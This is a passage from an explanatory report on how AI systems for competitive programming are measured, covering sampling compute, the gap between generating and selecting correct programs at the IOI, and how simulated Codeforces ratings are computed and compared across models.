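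Critics also objected that AlphaCode 2 could make up to ten attempts, apparently without the penalties human contestants receive for wrong answers. The technical report mentions only a simulated time penalty, which assumes the system works through the problems in order of difficulty and finishes sampling for the last one after two hours. When Chilli counted wrong attempts, the resulting rating still placed the system at about the 85th to 90th percentile of Codeforces users. Penalties cannot affect the 43% solve rate, and AlphaCode had the same ten-submission limit.

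Speed helped AlphaCode 2's rank even with the simulated delay. In one contest its performance rating was 2196, while contestants who solved the same problems more slowly had performance ratings as low as 1640.

### What Gemini Pro's undisclosed size leaves unknown

Google published parameter counts only for the two versions of Nano, the smallest Gemini models, at 1.8 and 3.25 billion. It described Pro as optimised for cost and speed, but did not give its size. The length of AlphaCode 2's samples is also unknown. The table shows how AlphaCode 2's total sampling compute would vary with the compute used per sample, relative to the compute for AlphaCode's million samples.

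| Cost of an AlphaCode 2 sample, relative to AlphaCode's | Compute to solve 25% | Compute to solve 43% |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 1/10,000 | 1 |
| 10 times as much | 1/1,000 | 10 |
| 100 times as much | 1/100 | 100 |

AlphaCode 2 almost certainly used less compute than AlphaCode to reach a 25% solve rate. To cancel the saving, each of its samples would have had to use 10,000 times as much compute as one of AlphaCode's. Even if every sample had filled Gemini's 32,768-token limit, about 43 times AlphaCode's maximum length, each token would have needed over 200 times as much compute, which is very unlikely for a model optimised for cost.

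AlphaCode 2 reached 43% with the same number of samples as AlphaCode, so it had no reduction in samples to offset any increase in compute per sample. Nobody outside Google can say whether AlphaCode 2 used more compute than AlphaCode to reach that score, or how much more. Google DeepMind says the system "remains too costly to operate at scale".

Even knowing Gemini Pro's parameter count would not answer the question, because models of the same size can differ greatly in speed. One design change to a 1-billion-parameter AlphaCode model made it generate samples about 13 times faster and barely changed its solve rate.

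Counting calls to a model has the same weakness as counting samples. *Code Generation with AlphaCodium* (2024) describes a system that calls a general-purpose model 15 to 20 times per solution to analyse the problem, write tests and repair the program. With GPT-4, five submissions and about 100 calls per problem, it solved 29% of the CodeContests test problems. AlphaCode had solved 29.6% with 100,000 samples and ten submissions per problem.

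The AlphaCodium paper claims an advantage of four orders of magnitude in the number of model calls, but it counts AlphaCode's 100,000 samples as a million calls. At one call per sample, which the paper itself assumes, the ratio is only about 1,000. The comparison also leaves out the compute used per call, and GPT-4's size is undisclosed.

*When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) reports that drawing independent samples did better on competitive programming problems than using agents that revise their programs over several steps, both by number of calls and by money spent.

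## Selection: o1-ioi and the difference between 50 and 10,000 submissions

In 2024, OpenAI entered its model o1-ioi in the International Olympiad in Informatics. It scored 213 points with the permitted 50 submissions per problem, just short of a bronze medal. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it would have scored 362.14, enough for gold. The higher score required no extra samples, so the difference comes from selection, or choosing which samples to submit without seeing the hidden tests.

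### The selection gap

The selection gap is what a system loses by submitting only a chosen few of its samples. For a system that picks one program out of N, *Verification Trap* (2026) defines it as

Gap@N = Oracle@N − Selected@N

On a single problem, Oracle@N is 1 if any of the N programs passes the hidden tests, and Selected@N is 1 if the chosen program does. The gap, Oracle@N minus Selected@N, is 1 only when the system picked a wrong program although a correct one was available. Averaged over many problems, Oracle@N is the coverage. At the IOI, the gap can be measured in points.

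A small gap does not prove that a system selects well, because a model that never writes a correct program has a gap of zero, so it helps to look at coverage too. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026), the open model GLM-5 wrote four samples per task and had at least one correct program for 88 programming tasks. A model then compared the four samples in a judging step, after which only 55 tasks ended with a correct submission. In 27 of the other 33, the judging step produced no choice.

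Higher coverage usually helps even when few submissions are allowed, but by less than pass@k suggests. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) compares drawing 250 samples per problem from five differently trained versions of a model with drawing them from the best single version. After filtering with public tests, the mixed pool did better at every number of submissions, including a gain of about two percentage points with one submission.

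### Why the correct program is hard to find

Public tests remove many wrong programs, but they are usually too small to catch slow programs or rare errors. Researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, give an example in *Open R1* (2025). They took seven Codeforces problems for which DeepSeek-R1 had written programs that passed every test available to them. Codeforces cuts off the tests it displays at about 500 characters, so they had only the shorter ones. When they submitted the programs to the site, all seven failed. Seven examples are too few to establish a failure rate, but they show that passing the visible tests can be weak evidence that a program is correct.

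IOI contestants have even less information for judging whether their programs are correct. In 2024 they could download the example tests and a sample grader, which runs their code on a given input. The IOI warned that sample graders are often simpler than the official ones, and that many print the program's answer without checking it.

Voting for the most common behaviour works when a model solves a problem most of the time, but on a hard problem, programs that share the same mistake can outnumber the correct ones. If 20 of 10,000 samples are correct and 2,000 make the same error, ten times as many samples would produce 200 correct programs and 20,000 with that error, so the vote would still select a wrong program.

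Samadi and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which 50 sampled programs to submit for each 2025 IOI problem. Random choice scored 300.10 points. Submitting from the largest clusters first, which had worked for AlphaCode on easier problems, scored 299.87. A majority vote over the programs' outputs scored 314.22. A tournament in which the model compared pairs of programs scored far higher.

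A learned scoring function, a model trained to predict whether a sample is correct, doesn't depend on correct programs being common. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* lists, for each Codeforces problem, how many of o3's 1,162 samples were correct and whether ten submissions ranked by such a function solved it. On 13 problems, between one and 14 samples were correct. Ten random submissions on each would have solved fewer than one of the 13 on average, but the ranked submissions solved seven. On one of those seven, the first submission was correct even though only six samples were. The ranked submissions failed on the other six problems, including one with seven correct samples.

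Selection is much easier when most samples are correct. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, choosing with the public examples gave a correct submission in 453 of the 457 cases where at least one of the four samples was correct, but 359 of those 457 cases had no incorrect programs. In the other 98, the public examples led to a correct choice in 94. Letting a model judge the programs, and submitting the first non-empty one when the judging gave no answer, led to a correct choice in 78.

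### How o1-ioi chose its submissions

OpenAI built o1-ioi from o1, a reasoning model (a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before it answers). OpenAI continued the reinforcement learning with an emphasis on difficult programming problems. The model learned to write better C++, run and repair its programs while reasoning, and present its answers in the format the IOI requires.

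The rest of the system was a test-time strategy designed by people, similar in outline to AlphaCode's. Because the IOI awards points by subtask, the developers made a separate version of the problem statement for each subtask, without the information about the others. They then drew 10,000 samples for each one.

The system then clustered the samples by their outputs on test inputs, as AlphaCode did. The model wrote programs to generate random inputs, and validators to check whether an input obeyed the limits of the subtask. The system kept an input if at least 75% of the validators accepted it, so a few faulty validators could not block a good input. It collected 256 inputs per subtask.

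The system scored each program using a learned scoring function, any errors on the generated inputs, and any failures on the public tests. A cluster's score was the average for its programs, minus a penalty for each submission already made from it. Because the score was an average, a small cluster could rank above a large one. The penalty moved the system on to other clusters after a failed submission. The developers set the weights by trying random combinations in a simulation of the submission process on problems from earlier IOIs.

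The system then submitted up to 50 programs per problem, taking the subtasks in turn and starting with the hardest. Each time, it submitted the best program from the best cluster for that subtask. Once a program earned full marks on a subtask, the system stopped submitting programs for that subtask.

Solving one subtask also helped with harder ones. Suppose one subtask allows lists of up to ten numbers and a harder one allows up to a million. A program with full marks on the easier subtask almost certainly gives correct outputs on all the short lists generated for it. The system could run the programs written for the harder subtask on the same lists and discard any whose outputs differed, which could eliminate thousands of wrong programs. This works only when each input has one correct output, because correct programs could otherwise give different outputs.

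### The scores at IOI 2024

o1-ioi had ten hours for the six problems, like the human contestants. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gave its official score, along with two scores for other ways of submitting its samples. The IOI set the medal thresholds that year at 359.71 points for gold, 289.31 for silver and 216.97 for bronze.

| Submissions per problem | How OpenAI chose them | Score out of 600 | Result |
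|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | At random (average) | 156 | No medal |
| 50 | Test-time strategy | 213 | 49th percentile, 4 points below bronze |
| 10,000 | No selection | 362.14 | 2.4 points above the gold threshold |

Because random picks from a large pool are no better than a small pool, the score of 156 is also an estimate of what o1-ioi would have achieved with 50 samples per problem. This makes it possible to separate the value of extra samples from the value of extra submissions:

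| Samples per problem | 50 submissions | 10,000 submissions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 156 | 156 |
| 10,000 | 213 | 362.14 |

In the top row, a higher submission limit doesn't help because there are no more samples to submit. In the left column, 200 times as many samples add 57 points. In the bottom row, the higher limit adds another 149 points with the same number of samples. This last increase is the selection gap, and it doesn't come from more inference compute, because OpenAI generated no extra samples and could skip clustering and ranking them.

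The samples were still necessary, because the model had to write a correct program before it could be submitted. With 10,000 submissions allowed, going from 50 samples to 10,000 adds 206 points. Under the contest's limit of 50 submissions, the test-time strategy gained 57 of those points, or 28%.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* prints the programs that produced the 362.14 points. Only ten programs were needed.

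| Problem | Score out of 100 | Programs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nile | 100 | 1 |
| Message | 79.64 | 1 |
| Tree | 30 | 2 |
| Hieroglyphs | 44 | 2 |
| Mosaic | 37 | 2 |
| Sphinx | 71.5 | 2 |

On Sphinx, one program earned half marks on every subtask, for 50 points. The other earned full marks on three subtasks worth a total of 43 points. Since the IOI keeps the best score for each subtask, the pair earned 43 points plus half of the remaining 57, for a total of 71.5.

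The contest allowed 300 submissions across the six problems, and these programs required only ten. o1-ioi could have reached the gold threshold within the rules if its selection method had picked those ten. Better selection could not have earned the other 238 points, because none of the submitted samples earned them.

The paper gives two different sample counts. It reports 10,000 samples per subtask when describing the strategy and later when comparing the results with o3, but 10,000 per problem in its account of the live contest. If the count was per problem, the 10,000 submissions included every sample. If it was per subtask, a problem with five subtasks had 50,000 samples, and 10,000 submissions covered only a fifth of them. Submitting the rest could not have lowered the score, so the selection gap would be at least 149 points. The discrepancy matters more for estimates of total compute,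 which would be several times larger with the per-subtask count.

Saengja, who won a bronze medal at the 2013 IOI and has coached students for the contest, suggests in *o1-ioi and o3 in competitive programming* that the model "knows" the solutions "very deep" inside its weights, and that further reinforcement learning could bring them out. In terms of coverage, the claim is that training can raise the chance of success on problems where it is already above zero. The 362.14 points show that the chance was above zero, but not how often a working program came from understanding the problem and how often from luck.

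### What the judge supplies

The judge's tests contain information that o1-ioi could not get by drawing more samples. The organisers know how to solve each problem, so they can check whether an output is correct, and they design inputs to expose slow programs and common mistakes. When a system submits 10,000 programs, the judge runs all of them on those tests and in effect selects among them. Running the tests takes little computing compared with writing the programs, but it depends on knowledge that the organisers deliberately keep from the contestants.

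According to the IOI's *General Assembly Minutes of the Meetings*, an organiser told team leaders in 2024 that contestants very rarely reach the limit of 50 submissions. On the first day, 370 contestants made just over 8,000 submissions, or about 22 each for three problems. One entrant making 10,000 submissions per problem would have made 30,000, almost four times as many as all the contestants together. The IOI rules for 2025 usually allow at most one submission a minute, and at that rate 10,000 submissions on a single problem would take almost seven days.

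o1-ioi used verdicts only to choose among programs it had already written, but verdicts can also guide the writing of new ones. GenCorrect, a method developed by Ficek and colleagues, does this over five rounds. In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs for a problem and the system submits ten. The prompt for the next round includes the scores on each subtask and three of the earlier programs.

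On the 2025 IOI problems, the researchers' 30-billion-parameter model scored 360.6 points after the first round and 468.2 after the fifth. A 550-billion-parameter model rose from 343.9 to 502.0. Each round also added samples and submissions, so the feedback may not explain all of these gains. On the 12 problems of the 2025 ICPC World Finals, where the judge only accepts or rejects a program, the smaller model went from solving 8.6 problems to 9.4 and then levelled off. The researchers suggest that the less detailed feedback was part of the reason.

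At the 2026 IOI, a version of the larger model adapted for the contest scored 535.4 points with at most 50 submissions per problem. The best human contestant scored 498.27. The run was unofficial, but it took place during the contest, before the problems became public.

### Could better tests have closed the gap?

Programmers often stress-test a fast program by writing a slow one that is simple enough to trust, then comparing the two on thousands of small random inputs. A system with enough compute could do this for every program it sampled. If its tests were good enough to identify the correct programs, it would gain nothing from extra submissions. On this view, o1-ioi lost the 149 points because its tests were weak, and using more compute for testing could have recovered them.

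The selection gap depends on both the model and the selection strategy, and a better strategy can shrink it without any new samples. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) measures how much a better choice could gain from the same test results. It uses up to 500 programs per task from the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Coder and tests written by a model. A method called CodeT ranks the programs by how many tests they pass and how many other programs pass the same ones. On LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, CodeT solved 26.3% of tasks, while the best possible choice based on the same results would have solved 34.0%. On the other three benchmarks, the difference was between 4.3 and 7.0 percentage points.

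Beyond that point, only better tests or better samples can help. On BigCodeBench, another of the four benchmarks, correct and incorrect programs often gave identical results on every generated test, so no selection rule could separate them.

Samadi and colleagues found that adding test inputs separated good programs from bad ones more cleanly, but also split the programs into more and smaller clusters. Comparing outputs shows that two clusters disagree, but not which one is right, so a system with only 50 submissions still needs some way to rank the clusters.

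A slow, trusted program can settle such disagreements, but only on inputs small enough for it to finish, and many wrong programs fail only on large ones. A system can time programs on large inputs without knowing the correct answers, but random inputs may not include the arrangement that makes a program slow. If the same model writes the solutions and the trusted program, it may also misread the problem the same way in both, and the tests will then favour the wrong solutions.

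o1-ioi had 256 validated inputs per subtask and still left 149 points unclaimed. The best evidence for the value of self-made tests comes from o3, which often wrote slow checking programs during its reasoning and passed the gold threshold with 50 submissions and a simpler selection rule. But o3 had also received much more training, so its score does not show how much o1-ioi would have gained from better tests alone.

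### Training and selection on Codeforces

The IOI scores don't show how much o1-ioi's extra training contributed, because OpenAI did not publish a score for o1 under the same conditions. Its simulated Codeforces contests, with ten submissions per problem, do allow a comparison. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports a rating after each change:

| System | Rating | Percentile | Gain |
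|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89th | – |
| o1-ioi, after further training on coding | 1807 | 93rd | 134 |
| Rejecting samples that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th | 285 |
| Full test-time strategy | 2214 | 98th | 122 |

Training added 134 rating points and the selection steps added 407, three quarters of the total gain. The public-test filter alone added more than twice as much as training and more than the rest of the strategy combined, although the other methods had less room to help once the filter had removed the obvious failures.

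Some of the gain from the selection steps probably comes from extra compute. To reject samples and still make ten submissions, a system has to draw more than ten samples, and OpenAI did not publish the number for each step. The 407 points therefore measure the gain from selecting from a larger pool, not from selection at a fixed number of samples. The order of the changes could also matter. OpenAI did not report o1's rating with the filter but without the extra training, so readers cannot check whether the filter would have helped o1 as much.

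Hugging Face later tested o1 itself on the IOI 2024 problems. It drew 50 samples per subtask and submitted up to 50 per problem, taking subtasks in turn from the last and preferring longer outputs. Without clustering or a learned scoring function, o1 came very close to the bronze threshold. o1-ioi had missed that threshold by four points with 10,000 samples. The result casts some doubt on how much the specialised training and selection strategy added at the IOI. However, the version of o1 available to outsiders in 2025 may have been better than the one OpenAI started from in 2024.

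## What a simulated Codeforces rating measures

AlphaCode, o1-ioi and o3 never competed live on Codeforces, so their ratings are estimates. The developers ran each system on past contests, worked out where it would have finished among the human contestants, and converted those places into a rating. *Solvita* (2026), which describes a system for competitive programming, states that such an estimate is not an official account rating, which also depends on the site's running updates and eligibility rules.

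### From contest places to a rating

Codeforces ratings work much like Elo ratings in chess. If contestant A has rating R_A and contestant B has rating R_B, the chance that A finishes above B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two contestants with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of finishing above the other. A contestant rated 1900 has a chance of 1/(1 + 10^(−1)), or 91%, of finishing above one rated 1500. Every 400 points of difference multiplies the odds by ten, so an 800-point lead gives a 99% chance.

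To rate a model from one contest, developers look for the rating at which the expected number of people finishing above the model equals the actual number. The expected number is the sum of each human contestant's chance of finishing above the model. In *CODEELO*, Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025) find this rating by binary search. They try a value, check whether the expected number is too high or too low, and narrow the range.

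Suppose 1,000 people enter a contest, of whom 100 are rated 2400, 400 are rated 2000 and 500 are rated 1600. Of the 1,000 entrants, 200 finish ahead of the model.

| Rating tried | Expected ahead, from the 2400s | From the 2000s | From the 1600s | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 91 | 200 | 45 | 336 |
| 2400 | 50 | 36 | 5 | 91 |
| 2200 | 76 | 96 | 15 | 187 |
| 2180 | 78 | 105 | 17 | 200 |

The model's rating for this contest is 2180. If it had solved one more problem and only 100 people had finished ahead, its rating would have been about 2377, so a single problem can be worth a couple of hundred points. Quan and colleagues found that most models' ratings had a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points across contests. Averaging over 54 contests cut the uncertainty to about 50 points. If o3's results varied as much over its 12 contests, the uncertainty would be roughly 90 to 140 points,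 though a model that solves more problems per contest may well be steadier.

The method becomes unstable near the top of the standings. Once a model is far above the field, halving the number of people ahead of it adds about 120 points to its rating. If the model wins, nobody is ahead of it, and no finite rating makes the sum zero. Quan and colleagues avoid this problem by matching the sum to the model's place, which is one more than the number of people ahead. This lowers the rating of a model in second place by about 120 points but barely changes the rating of one in 201st.

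### Combining several contests

Quan and colleagues rate each contest separately and take the average. OpenAI, in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, finds the single rating that makes all the observed ranks most likely, without giving more weight to contests with more participants. For a single contest the two methods agree, because the likelihood peaks where the expected number of people ranked ahead of the model equals the actual number.

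Over several contests, the average of a model's separate ratings can differ by hundreds of points from the single rating that best fits all its results. For a strong model, averaging gives much more weight to an occasional near-win. Suppose the model enters the invented contest twice, and 200 people finish ahead of it the first time but only one the second time. Its separate ratings are 2180 and about 3264, which average 2722, while the single rating that best fits both results is about 2376.

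AlphaCode's rating of 1238 came from a third method, in which Li and colleagues updated the rating after each contest in turn, as Codeforces does for people. They checked the method by reproducing real contestants' ratings to within 15 points. In Quan and colleagues' simplified description, Codeforces moves a rating halfway towards each new contest's result. By that description, the last three of the ten contests determine seven eighths of AlphaCode's rating.

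### How the simulations differ

OpenAI tested o1, o1-ioi and o3 on the same set of contests. CodeElo, a benchmark by Quan and colleagues, covers 33 models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, applies OpenAI's scoring rules to newer contests.

| System or benchmark | Contests | Attempts per problem | Judge | Submission time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
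| AlphaCode | 10, December 2021 | 10 | Codeforces | Simulated from the speed of 7,500 chips |
| OpenAI's models | 12, December 2023 to August 2024 | 10 | OpenAI's copy of the full tests | Median score of human solvers |
| CodeElo | 54, May to November 2024 | 8 | Codeforces | First minute |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 14, May to November 2025 | 10 | Tests written by experts | Median score of human solvers |

A model's simulated rating depends heavily on which contests are used. Codeforces sorts its rounds into divisions, from Division 1 for the strongest contestants to Division 4 for beginners, and some rounds combine divisions. On a perfect scale, a model would get about the same rating in each. Quan and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1-mini rated 1197 in combined Division 1 and 2 rounds, 1541 in Division 2, 1906 in Division 3 and 1792 in Division 4. They suggest that models do best in contests that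 match their level.

Speed probably contributes too. CodeElo assumes that a model submits within the first minute, so the model ranks above everyone who solved the same problems more slowly. In easy contests, many people solve the same few problems.

In all four simulations, the developers judged each attempt on a complete set of tests instead of pretests. DeepSeek used a set written by experts, and the others used the full Codeforces tests. A human whose program passes the pretests has little reason to keep working on the problem, and may learn only after the contest that it failed the full tests. In the simulations, a model that fails the full tests can still earn the points with its next attempt, which raises its rating. OpenAI expected the effect to be small, because pretests in Division 1 usually catch the same errors as the full tests and o3 rarely needed many attempts.

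Some rounds also have a "hacking" phase, in which contestants score points by finding inputs that break other people's programs. Li and colleagues left this phase out of AlphaCode's simulation and thought the omission made little difference.

Flawed tests can raise a rating by accepting wrong programs, or lower it by rejecting correct ones when a problem has several valid answers and the tests allow only one. Quan and colleagues found that 30 of 100 randomly chosen Codeforces problems accept several answers and need a special checking program. They avoided both errors by having a bot submit every program to Codeforces. OpenAI used its own copy of the tests, but submitted solutions to the hardest problems to Codeforces to check that the verdicts matched.

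Submission times affect the score because problems lose value during a contest. AlphaCode submitted programs in three batches, with one per problem by minute 14, up to five more by minute 62 and the rest by minute 110. Under the default Codeforces rules, a problem solved at minute 110 has lost 44% of its starting value. OpenAI gave o3's solutions the median human score, and says that using o3's real speed on a large cluster would have produced a higher rating.

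Contamination, where a model has already seen the problems or their solutions in training, would also raise a rating. Li and colleagues checked on their research dataset that using only training data older than the validation problems prevents this. They took one solution to each training problem and ran them all on the validation problems. These programs solved 4.1% of the validation problems when they split the dataset at random, and none when they split it by date.

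To check that the test problems were not in its training data, OpenAI used contests held after the data's cut-off date and also searched for similar problems. CodeElo relies on its contests being recent. DeepSeek's description of its Codeforces test gives the dates of the contests but not the date its training data ended.

### Why 1238 and 2724 are not on one exact scale

Taken literally, the 1,486-point gap between the ratings of AlphaCode and o3 means the odds of o3 finishing ahead would be about 5,200 to 1 in its favor. No contest tested this, because the two systems faced different problems and different competitors, and about two years separated AlphaCode's last contest from o3's first. The rules for submission times and the methods of fitting the ratings also differed.

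The contests also differed in difficulty. Each of AlphaCode's ten contests had at least one problem rated 900 or below, and the hardest problem it ever solved was rated 1800. Four of OpenAI's 12 were purely Division 1 rounds, whose easiest problems were rated between 1300 and 1700. AlphaCode would probably have solved nothing in some of these, and it is hard to tell how weak a contestant is from a tie for last place. In AlphaCode's contests, o3 would have solved nearly everything, so its rank would have depended mostly on the assumed submission times.

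Even so, o3 was far stronger. The gap is about one and a half times the widest range across divisions that Quan and colleagues measured for any model, which was 1,016 points for the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

A percentile depends on which people the rating is compared with, so converting a rating to a percentile does not solve the problem. AlphaCode's rating of 1238 put it above 72% of recently active users, but is at the 61st percentile in the table of human ratings that Quan and colleagues compiled in November 2024. OpenAI put GPT-4o's rating of 808 at the 11th percentile, but it is at the 31st in the same table.

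### The same model with several ratings

A model's rating depends on its inference budget but does not show what that budget was. Filtering and ranking samples raised o1-ioi's rating by 407 points with no further training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of the two DeepSeek-V4 models, has a rating of 2919 at its "High" reasoning setting and 3206 at "Max". By the formula, the model at Max would finish above the same model at High 84% of the time. DeepSeek allowed up to 128,000 tokens of context at High and 384,000 at Max, but did not publish how many tokens the model used on the Codeforces problems.

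The number of samples behind a rating can also vary widely under the same limit of ten submissions. For o3's rating of 2724, OpenAI drew 1,162 samples per problem and used a learned scoring function to choose ten. DeepSeek drew 32 samples per problem and chose ten at random. Choosing at random doesn't improve the submissions, so DeepSeek's ratings are what its models would get with just ten samples per problem, and the other 22 only make the estimate less noisy. Measured in samples, o3's budget was therefore over a hundred times DeepSeek's, though its samples may have been shorter or longer.

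Extra attempts help even without ranking. In CodeElo, o1-mini solved 27% of problems with one attempt and 40% with eight. Nearly all of the gain came by the fourth attempt. Quan and colleagues set the limit at eight partly to avoid overloading Codeforces. They note that the limit may make their ratings slightly too low, because a human can keep submitting as long as a solution is worth more than the penalties.

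Even the instructions in the prompt can change the rating. When Quan and colleagues let models choose a programming language, nearly all of them wrote Python more than 95% of the time. Every model they compared got a higher rating when told to use C++, which runs faster and so meets time limits more easily.

CodeElo also gave open models unequal reasoning budgets. The reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview could write up to 32,768 tokens per attempt and rated 1261. The others could write only 4,096, and the best of them rated 634. The comparison shows that long reasoning helps, but not how much of QwQ's lead came from its training and how much from its larger budget.

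The share of human contestants that a model beats, used in place of a fitted rating, also depends on the inference budget. On LiveOIBench, gpt-oss-120b beat a larger share of contestants at higher reasoning effort.

### Ratings of 2026 models

CodeElo's scores date from early 2025, when o1-mini led its table with 1578. Several models have since passed 3000 in their developers' own tests, and two of them scored close to 3500.

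| Model | Rating | Samples per problem | Attempts per problem | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, maximum effort | 3471 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 3455 | One answer, internal work not stated | 1 | Not stated |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, maximum effort | 3206 | 32, of which 10 used | 10 | Not stated |

The 16-point gap between the first two does not show that either model is better, because the two developers used different tests. Even on a shared scale, a gap of that size would give the higher-rated model only a 52% chance of finishing ahead.

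The Codeforces user dhuamanilu (2026) reported Google's figure of 3455 when the company released the new Deep Think in February, and noted that the model had no tools. The test was therefore stricter in one respect than o3's, since o3 could run code while reasoning. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that the test used 222 problems from contests held between April and October 2025, with a single attempt at each. It does not specify how much reasoning each attempt used, or whether Deep Think drafted several answers before giving one.

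Google DeepMind included only problems with a difficulty rating above 1500. Without scores on the easier problems, the model has no total score to compare with those of human contestants, so its rating cannot be calculated from contest places in the usual way. One alternative is to treat each problem as an opponent. Codeforces defines a problem's rating so that a contestant with the same rating has a 50% chance of solving it. Under the rating formula, a model rated 3455 has a 44% chance of solving a problem rated 3500. Google DeepMind does not explain how it calculated the rating.

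The highest figure comes from *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), published in September, which describes its Codeforces test only as an internal benchmark. The ratings it gives for DeepSeek's older models don't match those published earlier:

| Model at maximum effort | Rating in the DeepSeek-V4 report | Rating in the DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3206 | 3348 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3052 | 3289 |

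DeepSeek may have updated the models, since their scores on GPQA Diamond, a fixed set of science questions, also rose by about two percentage points. It may also have changed the contests or the scoring. The newer report does not explain the difference. If the test changed, subtracting 3206 from 3471 would overstate the progress. Within the newer report, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash leads DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 123 points.

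DeepSeek also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro under the same rules as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and gave them ratings of 3168 and 3052. These ratings are a better basis for comparison than ratings from different developers, although DeepSeek competes with both companies. DeepSeek published no Codeforces rating for the later Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

DeepSeek says that a rating of 3206 would put DeepSeek-V4-Pro 23rd among people on Codeforces, while o3 would have been in the top 200. The highest human rating in Quan and colleagues' table was 4009. Ratings this high rest on comparisons with very few people, so live contests are better evidence. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder* that an OpenAI system finished ahead of all the human entrants in a contest on AtCoder, another competitive programming site.

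The newer DeepSeek model also needs less compute per token, because it uses 16 billion of its parameters to generate each one, compared with 49 billion for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It may therefore have achieved its higher rating with less compute per problem, if it wrote fewer than about three times as many tokens as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek did not publish token counts for either model's Codeforces test.

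## Longer reasoning in each sample: o3 on Codeforces and IOI 2024

OpenAI's o3 passed the gold threshold on the 2024 IOI problems with 50 submissions per problem, while o1-ioi had needed 10,000. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* attributes this to reinforcement learning, which taught o3 to plan, test and repair its programs while reasoning, and presents o3 as working without the hand-designed search that o1-ioi needed. The paper's appendix supports that claim only in part, because OpenAI still drew 1,162 samples per problem and ranked them for o3's Codeforces rating.

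### Parallel and sequential spending

A developer with a fixed model can use more compute on a problem in parallel, by drawing more samples, or sequentially, by letting the model reason for longer in each one. Drawing more samples raises coverage but does not change p, the chance that a single sample is correct. Longer reasoning is meant to raise p.

Suppose that a sample of 10,000 tokens has a 1% chance of being correct. Ten such samples have a 9.6% chance of including at least one correct one. A single sample of 100,000 tokens uses the same number of tokens, and is the better choice if its chance of being correct is above 9.6%. It may be better even if its chance is slightly lower, because a developer with ten samples still has to pick out the correct one.

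One long sample takes more computation than several short ones with the same total number of tokens, though. A language model of the usual design compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so part of the computation grows with the square of a sample's length. One sample of 100,000 tokens takes about 5 billion of these comparisons, while ten samples of 10,000 take about 500 million in total. The long sample also takes at least ten times as long to generate if the developer has enough machines to generate the short ones in parallel.

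In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared sequential and parallel ways of using more tokens on 456 hard contest problems. They used a 36-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company ByteDance, which solved 34% of the problems with a single sample of about 60,000 tokens. In the sequential version, the model checked its program and, if it found a fault, used the criticism to write a new one, for up to 16 rounds. In the parallel version, it wrote up to 16 separate programs, checked each one eight times, and submitted the program with the most favourable verdicts.

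At about 160,000 tokens per problem, the sequential version solved 49% and the parallel version 45%. The sequential version reached 55% at about 500,000 tokens and then levelled off. Running 16 of these repair chains in parallel raised the solve rate to 61%, using 7.6 million tokens per problem. Repair uses tokens more efficiently at first, but starting again may work better once a model has settled on a bad approach.

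Some of the parallel version's disadvantage comes from choosing the wrong sample. In a separate test of an earlier version of the model, the eight samples included a correct program on 54% of the problems, but the model's own checks identified a correct one on only 48%.

### What reinforcement learning adds to a sample

OpenAI has not published the details of o3's training, but Zhang and colleagues describe a procedure of the same general kind. At each step, the model writes 32 samples for each of 16 problems. A judge runs the programs and gives a reward of 1 to those that pass every test and 0 to the rest, including any sample that exceeds the token limit. The training algorithm then makes the tokens in a sample more likely if its reward is above the average for that problem, and less likely if it is below.

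If eight of the 32 samples pass, the average reward is 0.25. Each correct sample is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. If all 32 fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, so the training set needs problems that the model already solves occasionally.

The reward depends only on the final program, so training strengthens any habit that makes correct programs more likely, even if no person thought of it. OpenAI reported that o1 learned in this way to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones, and try another approach when the current one failed.

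o1 and o3 also learned to run code. The model writes a program and asks for it to run. A separate, secure computer runs it and returns the output or error message as text, which becomes part of the sample, and the model continues writing from there. If the program fails a public test, the model can find the fault and write a new version. AlphaCode could only discard such a program. However many programs a model writes and runs along the way, the result counts as one sample and uses at most one submission.

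Models that cannot run code make some basic mistakes. For *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), olympiad medallists studied 125 failed submissions from OpenAI's o3-mini, which had no tools in the test, and 125 from people with similar ratings. o3-mini had 45 more submissions than the people did that failed even the examples in the problem statement.

Samples usually grow longer during this training. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the average number of tokens per sample across checkpoints (saved versions of a model in training). The extra length may not have caused the improvement, since later checkpoints had also had more training.

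The training increased the share of problems the model could solve with many samples, as well as the share it solved with one. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved about 20% of the problems with one sample and just under 60% with 256. Afterwards it solved about 38% and 73%, and it stayed ahead when the researchers compared the two versions at equal numbers of tokens. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* had found no such increase in the range of problems a model could solve. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model can learn more from programming than from mathematics because programming problems have many possible solutions and real tests to check them.

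### From 808 to 2724 on Codeforces

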